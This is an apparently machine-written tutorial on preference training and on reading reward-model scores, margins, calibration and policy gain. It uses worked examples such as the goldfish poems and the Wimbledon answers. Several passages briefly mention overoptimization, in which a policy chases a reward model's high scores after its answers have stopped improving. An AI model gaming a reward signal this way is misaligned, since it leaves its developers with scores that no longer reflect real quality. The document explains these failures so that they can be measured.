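# Judging preference training with an external reward model: scores, margins and their limits

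## Preference pairs, reward models and the policy being trained

Preference training is one of the last stages in making a language model. Developers first train a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Most then fine-tune it on written demonstrations of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Preference training usually comes after that and uses comparisons, each of which marks one answer to a request as better than another. The developers adjust the model so that answers like the better ones become more probable. To check whether this worked, they often use a second network, called a reward model, to score the new answers, and see whether the scores have risen. How much a rise proves depends on how the reward model was built and what other role it had in the training.

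A prompt is the text given to a language model, and a completion is the text the model produces. For any prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible completion, and it generates text by sampling from that distribution. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward, a "policy" is anything that picks actions with given probabilities. Researchers in that field also use the word for the language model being trained. The starting model is the policy before preference training.

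### A pair of goldfish poems

In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert builds a preference pair from a prompt that asks for a short poem about a goldfish, with every sentence starting with the letter g. He ran OpenAI's GPT-4.5-Preview once on the full prompt and once without the letter rule. The first poem, which opens "Golden swimmer, circling slow", follows the rule. The second opens "In circles bright, the goldfish glides", and none of its sentences starts with g. Both poems go into the dataset under the full prompt, the first as the chosen completion and the second as the rejected one.

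Nobody had to read the poems to label this pair, because the way Lambert made them determines which one follows the rule. Pairs for mathematics problems can be labeled similarly, with a correct answer as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected. Most requests have no such check, so somebody has to compare the answers.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected its preference pairs. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn. They picked the more helpful and honest reply, marked how strongly they preferred it, and continued the conversation from there. The researchers discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. The labels were noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the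 time, where chance would give 50%, and the workers often preferred replies that contained dead links. OpenAI used screened contractors for its InstructGPT models, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that they agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which means a second labeler would still have swapped chosen and rejected on more than a quarter of the pairs.

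Language models can also label preference pairs. A developer may give a model a written rubric and have it either compare two completions or rate several individually. In the second case, the developer then pairs the top-rated completion with a random lower-rated one, as in the UltraFeedback dataset. Lambert writes that outsiders do not know the balance between human and AI labels behind the latest models, and that as of 2026 nobody had released an open model together with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

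"Chosen" means better than the other completion in the pair. Both can be wrong, or both right, and the pair can still be useful for training.

### From pairs to a score

A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. For InstructGPT, researchers took a supervised fine-tuned model, replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, and trained the model to score a completion given its prompt. For training data, labelers ranked four to nine completions of each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. The researchers kept all the pairs from one prompt together in training because shuffling them among the others made the model overfit within a single pass. The reward model had 6 billion parameters and was used to train policies with up to 175 billion.

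To turn comparisons into scores, developers mostly rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every completion has some underlying worth *r*, and that the chance of a person preferring A to B is exp *r*(A) divided by the sum of exp *r*(A) and exp *r*(B). Dividing top and bottom by exp *r*(A) leaves an expression in which only the difference matters:

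$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, and σ, the sigmoid or logistic function, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a reward model scores the g poem at 2.0 and the other at 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the predicted share of labelers who would pick the g poem is about 82%.

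Training runs the formula in the other direction. The labels are known, and the developers look for the scores that make them most probable, by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

averaged over all the pairs. With the scores above, the goldfish pair contributes a loss of 0.20. Had the two scores been the other way round, it would contribute 1.70. A pair in the wrong order therefore pulls hard on the network, and a pair with a wide gap in the right direction hardly pulls at all.

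Bradley and Terry's formula is a modelling choice. In their review of the field, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) write that researchers adopted it on heuristic grounds and that a formal justification for language models came only later. They add that plain classifiers, which treat chosen completions as positives and rejected ones as negatives, can also rank completions correctly and often do better when the labels are noisy.

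A generative judge is a language model that reads instructions and one or more completions, then writes its verdict or grade as text instead of outputting a scalar. Using a model this way is called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model).

### Getting preferences into the policy

The original method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The policy receives a prompt and writes a completion, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimization (PPO), changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring completions more probable. This phase uses no human labels. For InstructGPT, it ran on 31,000 prompts, and all the feedback on the answers came from the reward model.

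Left to itself, such a loop would chase whatever the reward model scores highly, so developers subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the usual objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where π is the policy, π_ref the starting model and β a number that sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first distribution has moved from the second:

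$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

One can estimate the divergence of the trained policy from the starting model by sampling completions from the policy and averaging the log-probability of each under the policy minus its log-probability under the starting model. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the policy's completions are typically ten times as probable under the policy as under the starting model, the divergence is about 2.3, the natural log of 10.

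The penalty discourages the policy from moving far from the model it started as. Rafailov and colleagues say this is needed because a reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, and because a policy trained without the penalty can collapse into a few high-scoring answers. The InstructGPT team added it to limit overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising after the answers have stopped getting better. Developers vary a good deal in how strong they make the penalty. Bai and colleagues set the coefficient at 0.001, and divergences typically stayed under 100, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1 points of reward. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 0.1 shifts an even preference to 52.5%. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

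Best-of-n doesn't require training the policy. For the goldfish prompt, one could have the starting model write sixteen poems, score them with the reward model and return the top one. This changes the distribution of outputs the reader sees, but not the model's weights. For a summarization experiment that kept the top *k* of *N* samples, Bai and colleagues cite a divergence of log(*N*/*k*), or about 2.8 for the best of sixteen. Sun and van der Schaar report that best-of-n can compete with reinforcement learning on quality. However, every answer requires *n* generations, which some developers avoid by fine-tuning the model on the winning completions.

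With direct preference optimization (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues removed the separate reward model from the training loop. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the best policy's probability for each completion is the starting model's probability multiplied by an exponential of the reward, then rescaled. Solving that equation for the reward expresses it through the policy's own probabilities relative to the starting model's. Substituting this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula eliminates the separate reward model and leaves a classification loss on stored pairs. Each update on the goldfish pair pushes towards a higher probability for the g poem and a lower one for its rival, and the push is strongest where the policy's implied ranking is wrong. The policy generates nothing during training. The starting model remains in the formula and still acts as a leash on the policy.

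In their experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO and matched or outperformed it in summarization and single-turn dialogue. Sun and van der Schaar cite later studies in which carefully tuned PPO outperformed DPO, but they still consider DPO more stable and easier to tune.

### The jobs of a reward model

A reward model can label or select preference pairs, supply the training signal (as in RLHF), or judge the finished policy. DPO has no reward model in its loss, but one may still have influenced a DPO run by scoring the candidate completions used to make the pairs.

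Bai and colleagues used reward models, which they call preference models, in all these ways in one project. To collect harder comparisons, they had a model write several replies, most often sixteen, and used a preference model to pick which ones crowdworkers saw. This setup produced 52,000 helpfulness comparisons. Preference models then provided the reward for reinforcement learning. In a separate robustness test, they split their comparisons in half and trained one preference model on each half. They trained policies against the first model and scored them with the second.

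Reward models can also be used to select models and prompts. The InstructGPT team used reward-model scores to decide which version of the supervised model to keep, so the reward model influenced the starting model for reinforcement learning. The scores also helped set one of the baselines. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best opening text to put before GPT-3's prompts, and the team used the text with the highest score. For the main results, the team relied on human labelers.

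Researchers in machine translation and summarization were using automatic metrics to score generated text long before RLHF. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that these metrics and reward models do the same task, but that the two fields rarely draw on each other's work. By his count, citations from one field to another made up fewer than 10% of the papers cited. He also tested CometKiwi, a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters, on the hard part of a benchmark for reward models. It picked the better of two English-to-Chinese translations 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o, a far larger general model. It did much worse than GPT-4o on translations into English, so the results favour specialized metrics only in some cases. Gehrmann wants the two fields to share methods but keep their models separate, because a measure that becomes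 a training target stops being a good measure.

### What "external" means

A reward model is external to a policy when it is a separate network that scores a completion using only the prompt and the completion, without the policy's probabilities. The gap of 1.5 between the two goldfish poems is therefore an external margin. An external reward model may also have been used to supply the reward in training, pick the pairs or choose which version of the policy to keep. A held-out reward model is an external one whose scores were not used for any of these purposes.

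Even a held-out reward model can share much with the policy. Developers often build reward models from the same supervised model that the policy starts from, so the two networks can begin with nearly identical weights. They may also learn from the same labelers. Bai and colleagues warn that their two preference models could share the same blind spots, although they were trained on separate halves of the data. The problem also arises with human judges. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a procedure its researchers called "perilous", in which they bought training labels from the data company Scale and then had Scale's labelers evaluate the resulting models. A good result showed that the policy had fitted those labelers' judgments, which might not have captured what the researchers cared about.

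## What a reward score and a score margin mean

A reward model's score for a single completion is meaningful only when compared with another completion's score for the same prompt. A score of 3.2 or −4.0 doesn't show whether an answer is good or bad, because training leaves the zero point arbitrary for each prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the external margin, the difference between two such scores, into the predicted share of labelers who would prefer one completion to the other.

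### A scale without a zero

If two completions of a prompt score 3.2 and 1.2, the margin is 2.0. σ(2.0) is about 0.88, so the prediction is that about 88% of labelers would choose the first. If two completions of another prompt score −4.0 and −5.0, the margin is 1.0 and the prediction is about 73%. Adding 5 to all four scores changes neither the margins nor the predictions.

The same holds for any constant *c*(*x*) that depends on the prompt alone:

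$$\big(r(x,A)+c(x)\big)-\big(r(x,B)+c(x)\big)=r(x,A)-r(x,B)$$

The training loss depends on the scores only through this difference, so it is the same for every *c*(*x*), and no number of comparisons can show which *c*(*x*) is right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, concludes that researchers should evaluate a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its downstream effects, and should not treat the raw score as an absolute utility.

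The constant can differ from prompt to prompt because labelers only compare responses to the same prompt. In chess, two players who have never met can still be ranked through common opponents. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026), a review of the statistics, describes this with a graph that joins every two items someone has compared: if the graph is connected, the comparisons determine all the scores up to one shared constant. In preference data, no comparison links a poem written for one prompt to tax advice written for another, so the graph has a separate piece for each prompt, and each piece has its own constant.

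A neural network computes every score with the same weights, so the constants are not fully independent, and similar prompts tend to end up with similar ones. *ResponseRank* (2025), which trains reward models on the strength of preferences as well as their direction, still makes the classical point that comparisons are meaningful only between items linked by similar training comparisons. A poem that scores 3.2 and a piece of tax advice that scores −4.0 could serve their purposes equally well.

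Bai and colleagues tested their preference models for gender bias by scoring sentences about 76 occupations, filled in with gendered words. The score of any one sentence was uninformative on its own, so they compared score gaps between sentences about the same occupation. They compared the gap between "mother" and "father" with the gap between two words for the same gender. The gaps within a gender were at least as large as the gaps across genders, which they took as a sign that the models had no substantial bias.

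### Computing a margin

Developers train chat models on conversations in which special markers show where each turn begins and ends. The layout of these markers, called the chat template, differs between model families. To score a policy's completion, one strips out the policy's markers and formats the prompt and completion with the judge's template and tokenizer. If the template is wrong, the judge usually still returns a score without an error message, even though the input is unlike anything in its training data.

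Most reward models process text from left to right, so the network's state at each token reflects only that token and the ones before it. Only the state at the last token reflects the whole answer, so the scoring layer computes the score from that state. Bai and colleagues added a special end-of-context token to every sample and took the score there, which seemed to improve their preference models. If a judge was trained with such a token and a script leaves it out, the score is taken at the answer's last token, such as a full stop, where the scoring layer was not trained.

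Every judge has a maximum input length, and software usually cuts anything longer. For most of Bai and colleagues' preference models, the limit was 1,024 tokens, including the earlier turns of the conversation. A cut at the end removes the last part of the answer along with any end token, and a cut at the start can remove the question. The margin is distorted most when only one of the two completions is over the limit, because it then compares a whole answer with a fragment. An evaluator can leave out such pairs and report how many there were, but this removes the longest answers from the test.

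Padding can also cause scoring errors. Software that scores many texts at once adds filler tokens to make them equal in length, so the last position in a row may hold filler. The script has to find the last real token of each text. Some models use the same token for filler and for the end of a text, and a script that steps back one position from the first filler token then misses the end token. A simple check is to score a completion by itself and again in a batch with a much longer one. The two scores should agree up to rounding.

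A score margin is one completion's score minus another's for the same prompt. Sixteen completions of one prompt yield 120 margins, but these are all computed from the same sixteen scores, so they amount to far fewer than 120 independent pieces of evidence.

### Written verdicts and multiple scores

With a generative judge, the researcher usually puts both completions into one input, labels them A and B, and asks for the letter of the better one. The letter gives only a direction. For a size, one looks at the probabilities the judge assigned to the two letters at the point where it wrote one of them:

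$$m = \log p(\text{“A”}) - \log p(\text{“B”})$$

This margin is the log-odds of the verdict. Probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 give a margin of log 3, about 1.10, and σ(1.10) is about 0.75, so the margin has the same form as a Bradley-Terry margin.

The order of the completions can affect the result. Researchers therefore run the comparison twice with the completions swapped, compute both margins in favour of the same completion, and average them. Suppose the g poem's margin is 1.8 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, for an average of 1.2. If coming first gives a completion the same advantage in both runs, that advantage is 0.6 and averaging cancels it exactly.

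The log-odds of the verdict letter work poorly as a margin when the judge writes out its reasoning first, because the reasoning has usually determined the letter already, and the log-odds are very large even for a close pair. An alternative is to sample the whole judgment many times and take the log-odds of the share of As. This needs a small correction, because twenty As out of twenty would otherwise give an infinite margin.

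Some reward models return several scores, for instance one each for helpfulness, safety and accuracy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists such models among the remedies for what it calls "scalar collapse", the squeezing of every kind of quality into one number. To get a single margin, one subtracts attribute by attribute and takes a weighted sum:

$$m = \sum_k w_k\,\big(r_k(x,A)-r_k(x,B)\big)$$

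Weighting the attribute scores combines them into one number again, but the weights are visible to everyone. If completion A leads by 1.5 on helpfulness and trails by 1.0 on safety, equal weights of 0.5 give a margin of 0.25 in its favour. Weights of 0.3 on helpfulness and 0.7 on safety give −0.25. Such reversals happen in practice. Bai and colleagues found that preference models trained mainly to evaluate helpfulness did much worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and that those trained mainly to evaluate harmlessness did much worse than chance on helpfulness comparisons. Evaluators have to fix the weights before looking at the results, and should also report the margin on each attribute.

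### Summarizing many margins

A single pair proves little, so researchers compute margins over a whole set, usually as the chosen completion's score minus the rejected one's. Suppose ten pairs give these margins:

0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.5, −0.1, 0.3, 12.0, −0.2, 0.4, 0.2

Accuracy is the share of margins that are positive, here 80%. A margin of 0.2 counts the same as a margin of 12.0, so a judge that barely separates most pairs can have the same accuracy as one that separates them widely. Accuracy also depends on how the researchers picked the pairs, since it is easier to score a poem above gibberish than above a slightly worse poem.

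The mean margin is 1.4, which is larger than nine of the ten values, because the pair with a margin of 12.0 contributes most of it. A mean can also be well above zero when the judge ranks most pairs wrongly, if the few correct margins are large enough. The median, 0.3, describes the typical pair much better, but it would be the same if the 12.0 were 0.6 or the −0.2 were −20, so it is no use for detecting rare disasters.

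The standard deviation of the ten margins is about 3.5, but it would be about 0.2 without the 12.0. We can't tell from the spread alone whether the pairs differ a lot in quality or the judge simply produces large numbers. A histogram needs no data beyond the margins and would make the outlier obvious.

Applying the sigmoid to each margin and then averaging gives 60%, the predicted share of choices that go to the chosen completions. Averaging the margins first gives σ(1.4), or about 80%. This is the prediction for a hypothetical pair with the average margin, and the outlier inflates it.

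*WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on users' ordinary conversations with chatbots, plots accuracy on the pairs whose margin exceeds a threshold, together with the share of pairs that exceed it. The plot shows how reliable a judge's large margins are and how often they occur.

### Why two judges' margins differ in size

The Bradley-Terry formula does not fix the zero point of the scores, but it does fix their unit, because doubling every score would double every margin and change the predicted percentages. Even so, two reward models give very different margins for the same pair of answers. In *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026), for example, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues scored answers to the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019" with two openly available reward models.

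| Answer | Title won | Skywork V1 | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | men's singles | −1.3 | 0.084 |
| Barbora Strýcová | women's doubles | −1.7 | 0.048 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | women's doubles | −8.2 | 0.042 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | men's doubles | −15.4 | 0.031 |
| Robert Farah | men's doubles | −19.3 | 0.032 |
| Jack Sock | none | −18.8 | 0.035 |
| Martina Hingis | none | −21.9 | 0.031 |

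Both models score Djokovic, a correct answer, above Sock, a wrong one. The margin is 17.5 for Skywork and 0.049 for ArmoRM. The sigmoid turns these margins into probabilities of nearly 100% for Skywork and 51% for ArmoRM. Djokovic has by far the highest ArmoRM score in the table, even though 51% suggests that the model barely distinguishes it from Sock.

The size of a margin depends on the labels, the training and the loss function. Noisy labels shrink margins. If labelers split 70 to 30 on a certain kind of pair, a well-fitted reward model gives it a margin of about 0.85, compared with about 4.6 if they split 99 to 1. Training can enlarge margins because, on pairs the model already ranks correctly, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, with no upper limit. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes Bradley-Terry models whose predicted probabilities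 converge to 1, and adds a penalty that restrains the growth of the margin. Some developers use loss functions that require a minimum gap between the two scores. Others do not train on the Bradley-Terry formula at all, in which case there is no particular reason to read the sigmoid of the margin as a probability.

Bai and colleagues compared preference models of seven sizes, and they removed each model's arbitrary zero by centring its scores. They scored several thousand held-out samples with each model and subtracted the model's mean on that set from all its scores, which let them plot different models on one axis. They apologize that plots in different parts of their paper may use different held-out sets, so heights may not be comparable across those plots. Centring removes one constant for each model but leaves the separate constants for each prompt. It doesn't change any margin, because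 the mean cancels when one score is subtracted from another.

To compare the sizes of margins from two judges, one has to divide each margin by the spread of that judge's scores. For the seven answers above, the standard deviation of the scores is about 8.0 for Skywork and 0.0176 for ArmoRM. The margin between Djokovic and Sock is then 2.2 standard deviations for Skywork and 2.8 for ArmoRM, so the two margins are similar in size. In practice, one would measure the spread on a large reference set, the same for both judges, and preferably from score differences within prompts, since a spread across prompts includes the arbitrary constants.

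A margin expressed in standard deviations can no longer be converted to a probability with the sigmoid. It also depends on the reference set, where a few nonsense completions can widen the spread and make every other margin look small. When a prompt's completions are all about equally good, standardizing each prompt separately stretches their trivial differences to the same width as real differences on other prompts.

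### When a margin is a probability

A judge is calibrated if people agree with it as often as its margins predict. For example, people should choose the higher-scoring completion in about 88% of pairs with a margin near 2.0. Bai and colleagues tested this by grouping held-out comparisons by margin and plotting each group's accuracy alongside the sigmoid curve. Preference models trained only on helpfulness data followed the curve very closely. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident, meaning people agreed with them a little more often than the margins implied.

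The agreement weakened at high scores. Among pairs in which both completions scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as the threshold rose. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because two high-scoring completions have similar scores and are hard to tell apart. But the preference models had also seen few excellent answers in training, which Bai and colleagues blame for the loss of calibration. Preference training moves a policy into that high-scoring range. Their final preference model was right on 74% of comparisons between answers from the early models, 70% between winners of a best-of-n selection, and 67% between answers from policies already trained with reinforcement learning.

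A large margin can also be wrong on unfamiliar text. In one test pair, written by people, someone asks how US presidential elections work. The better reply admits to not knowing and suggests a web search, while the worse one is a fluent explanation with mistakes, such as a wrong number of electors. Bai and colleagues' preference models scored the explanation much higher, possibly because they were trained only on text written by models.

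Adding margins can also overstate a preference. If A leads B by 2 and B leads C by 2, A must lead C by 4. A lead of 2 implies that people prefer the higher-scored response 88% of the time, and a lead of 4 implies 98%. Bai and colleagues point out that the two 88% predictions can be well calibrated while the 98% is too high, because human preferences need not fit on a single scale.

To measure calibration with one number, researchers mostly use the expected calibration error. They sort the predictions into bins and, for each bin, take the gap between the average predicted probability and the frequency with which the prediction came true:

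$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{freq}_b-\text{conf}_b\big|$$

where *n_b* is the number of predictions in bin *b*. If the predictions in a bin average 88% and people agreed with 80% of them, that bin contributes a gap of 0.08, weighted by its size. The result depends on how one draws the bins. A low error is also no proof of a good judge, since one that gave every pair a margin of zero would predict 50% each time and, with the completions in random order, would be perfectly calibrated.

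Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, computed this error for the Bradley-Terry models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a benchmark that offers one correct answer and three incorrect ones for most prompts. More accurate models tended to be better calibrated. This link was strongest on safety and on spotting off-topic answers, and weakest on mathematics and precise instructions. They suggest that confidence is a poorer guide to correctness in the last two because a small slip makes an answer completely wrong. Their appendix gives the probability of an answer as its score divided by the sum of the four scores. This works only if "score" means the exponential of the model's output, because raw outputs can be negative and adding a constant to them would change the ratio.

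Platt scaling uses human labels to turn a badly scaled judge's margins into probabilities. It replaces σ(*m*) with σ(*am* + *b*) and chooses *a* and *b* to match the labels. *WildReward* fitted the two numbers on half of a benchmark and measured the calibration error on the other half. When the order of the two completions is arbitrary, *b* should be zero so that the probabilities for A over B and for B over A add up to 100%. If ArmoRM's margins then needed an *a* of 40, for instance, the margin of 0.049 in the Wimbledon example would become 1.96, which gives a probability of about 88%. The fit holds only for the kind of pairs that the labels came from.

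### Equally good answers

Hsieh Su-wei and Barbora Strýcová won the women's doubles at Wimbledon together, so they are equally correct answers to the request. Yet Skywork scores Strýcová 6.5 points higher, which the sigmoid converts into a prediction that more than 99% of people would prefer that answer. Both reward models also score Farah, who won a title, below Sock, who did not.

The Bradley-Terry formula can represent a tie as a margin of zero, which gives each text a 50% chance of being preferred. But researchers usually drop ties from the training data, as Bai and colleagues did, and a network that outputs a continuous number almost never gives two different texts the same score. Viswanathan and colleagues call this tendency to separate equally good texts oversensitivity, and measure it separately from the ability to tell good from bad. They treat a score gap smaller than some tolerance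 as a tie. Discriminative ability is the chance that the better of two completions wins by more than the tolerance, and specificity is the chance that the scores of two equally good completions differ by less than the tolerance.

Four reward models were tested on the part of RewardBench 2 in which a prompt has several correct answers. Scores were normalized within each prompt to put them on one scale, and the tolerance was set at 10% of the spread. Discriminative ability was between 93% and 99%. Specificity was between 35% and 45%, so the models separated equally good answers more than half the time.

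Their simple model shows how a reward model can have high accuracy and still give equal completions different scores. Suppose true quality comes in whole steps, each worth *s* points of score, and the reward model adds an error somewhere between −*s*/2 and *s*/2. A better completion then always scores higher than a worse one, so accuracy on unequal pairs is perfect. But two equal completions still get different errors, and the chance that their scores differ by more than a tolerance of ε steps is (1 − ε)². That chance is 81% with a tolerance of a tenth of a step. Raising the tolerance to half a step lowers it to 25%, but then the score gap exceeds the tolerance for only 87.5% of pairs that truly differ by one step.

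The proposed remedy is to run the reward model several times with a random part of the network switched off, measure how much each score varies, and group the completions whose scores are probably within a set distance of each other. For GRM, one of the four reward models, this raised specificity from 41% to 79% but lowered discriminative ability from 97% to 83%. For Skywork V1, specificity rose less, from 42% to 53%, and discriminative ability fell by less than two points.

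Readers may not find the answers equally good. Djokovic is more famous than any doubles player, so many may prefer his name as an answer. Viswanathan and colleagues regard such preferences as artefacts of context or bias. They belong in a margin meant to predict what people pick, but not in one meant to measure quality. Even if the margin is meant to predict choices, it is hard to believe that 99% of people would favour one doubles partner over the other. A small positive margin is therefore weak evidence of any difference, and one should report the share of margins inside a stated tolerance along with the accuracy.

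### Two bad answers

*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) addresses the opposite case, in which a reward model gives a wide margin to an answer that nobody would accept. This can happen because the chosen completion only has to be better than the rejected one.

They change the question put to the labeler by adding an outside option, which is to reject all the answers. A prompt's rejection threshold then supplies the missing zero. They define *R*(*x*, *y*) as the completion's score minus that threshold, and the chance that a labeler picks completion *i* becomes

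$$P(i \mid x)=\frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{1+\sum_j e^{R(x,y_j)}}$$

The 1 in the denominator represents the outside option, whose score is zero by definition. A positive *R* means that a labeler is more likely to accept the answer than reject it. If two completions have *R* values of −1 and −4, the margin is 3, and 95% of labelers would pick the first in a forced choice. If labelers could also reject both, 72% would do so and only about 27% would pick the first. The margin is the same with or without the outside option, so no number of ordinary pairwise comparisons can reveal that most labelers would reject both answers.

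The zero point depends on how researchers handle the data. Rejections may be much rarer or more common than choices, and Rho and Lee show that evening out the numbers shifts every score. Discarding half of the rejections, for example, raises all the scores by log 2, about 0.7, so some unacceptable answers score above zero. An earlier dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, already had a label for pairs in which neither answer was valid, but its makers used the label only to decide which samples to discard.

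Rho and Lee tested the idea on film reviews. They had a small language model continue the openings of negative reviews, aiming for positive continuations. A sentiment classifier stood in for the labelers and defined which continuations were acceptable. On 1,000 prompts, the new reward model passed 104 unacceptable continuations as acceptable with one sample per prompt and 210 with best-of-32, although the average true quality rose. On a hard prompt, nearly all the samples are bad, so drawing more of them gives the reward model more chances to overrate one. When Rho and Lee raised the acceptance threshold to allow for the number of samples, the errors dropped to 63 and average quality fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. The simulated labelers all had the same threshold and chose by exactly the formula that the reward model assumes. Human labelers would differ in what they accept, so with real data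 a score of zero would separate acceptable from unacceptable continuations less sharply.

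## How an external reward model measures a change in the policy

A reward model can score any completion of a prompt, but finding out whether training improved a policy requires scoring completions that the policy itself wrote. The ready-made pairs in a preference dataset are not a substitute for these completions.

### Which completions to score

The external margin of a stored pair does not depend on the policy. The margin between the two goldfish poems is 1.5 before training, after training and for any other policy. The average external margin over a dataset depends on how far the judge agrees with the labels and how different the paired answers are, so it cannot show that training worked. People confuse the external margin with the implicit margin partly because DPO software logs the implicit margin for these same pairs. The implicit margin does change during training, because it depends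 on the policy's own probabilities.

To measure improvement, researchers ask the starting model and the trained policy to each write a new poem about a goldfish, score both poems with the same judge, and subtract the starting model's score from the trained policy's. The policy gain is the average of these differences over many held-out prompts.

Some developers also look at the gap between the best and the worst of a policy's own samples. They often have these scores already because they build new training pairs from those two samples, as *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) does. A shrinking gap is ambiguous. Suppose the starting model writes eight goldfish poems that score between −1.0 and 2.0, with a mean of 0.5. After training, eight new poems all score between 1.7 and 2.0, so the gap has fallen from 3.0 to 0.3 because the bad poems are gone. But the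 gap would also be small, at 0.2, if the policy now wrote nearly the same mediocre poem every time and scored between 0.4 and 0.6. The mean score distinguishes these two cases, but it doesn't show whether the better policy also lost variety, since one good poem repeated eight times would have a high mean too.

Loss of variety is a common side effect. Bai and colleagues write that RLHF tends to lower a policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability over different completions. They collected data from several snapshots at once partly to compensate. Measuring variety directly is better than inferring it from scores. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026), for example, reports Distinct-1 and Distinct-2, the shares of distinct words and two-word sequences in the generated text. The gap between the best and worst scores also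 grows with the number of samples. If scores follow a normal curve, the expected gap is about 2.8 standard deviations for eight samples and 3.5 for sixteen.

### Running the comparison

The evaluator needs prompts that neither the policy nor, if possible, the judge saw in training. Splitting a preference dataset at random may not be enough. In Bai and colleagues' data, a conversation typically contains about four comparisons, and the later prompts include the earlier turns, so each conversation has to stay on one side of the split.

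Both models then answer every prompt with the same system prompt, length limit and decoding settings. The main decoding settings are temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable tokens, and top-p, which excludes the least probable tokens before each draw. Bai and colleagues found that people preferred their RLHF policies' answers without top-p, so they turned it off for every snapshot they compared, including the starting model. Their models' ratings were then closer together than in an earlier study by the same group, and they name this setting as the main difference.

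*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against setting a model's temperature to zero to reduce noise, unless one wants to study the model at that temperature. Temperature zero makes the model give nearly the same answer every time, but it can increase the variance between questions. In Miller's example, a model answers true/false questions, and its chance of being right varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature zero, each chance becomes either 0 or 1, so the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and resampling can't reduce it. Sampling one answer per question at the ordinary temperature also gives a total variance of 1/4, so temperature zero doesn't lower the total.

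One judge scores both sets of completions. With *x_i* as the *i*-th of *n* prompts, the evaluator computes

$$d_i = r(x_i, y_i^{\text{trained}}) - r(x_i, y_i^{\text{start}}), \qquad \text{policy gain} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i$$

and the win rate is the share of prompts with a positive *d_i*. Subtracting prompt by prompt removes each prompt's arbitrary constant. The gain would be the same if one subtracted the two overall means, as long as both models answered the same prompts. But the win rate and the uncertainty both depend on the individual differences, so one should store them. Exact ties happen when a lightly trained policy gives word for word the same answer as before, and the usual convention is to count each as half a win.

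Scoring the dataset's chosen completions for the same prompts makes the policy's gain easier to interpret. Suppose the starting model averages −1.0, the trained policy 0.2 and the chosen completions 0.5. The gain of 1.2 then covers 80% of the distance from the starting model to the chosen completions, which is more informative than 1.2 points on an arbitrary scale. These scores also help catch changes in the evaluation setup. The text of the chosen completions is fixed, so if their average score changes between two evaluations, the judge, the template or the prompt set has changed. A policy can score higher than the chosen completions, because each of them only had to be better than one alternative. A judge trained on these completions may also score them too highly.

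Some researchers compare the policy only with the dataset's completions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses GPT-4 as the judge and treats the policy's win rate over the dataset's completions as a proxy for true quality. Measuring a change in the policy also requires the starting model's win rate. A policy that beats the dataset's completions 45% of the time has improved if it started at 30% and got worse if it started at 50%.

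### When gain and win rate disagree

Suppose the differences on five prompts are +0.4, +0.3, +0.2, +0.5 and −3.9. The trained policy scores slightly higher on four prompts and much lower on one, so its win rate is 80% but the policy gain is −0.5. Whether this is acceptable depends on what went wrong on the fifth prompt, so the evaluator should read the two completions behind the −3.9. The new answer may be harmful or false, or the length limit may have cut it off mid-sentence.

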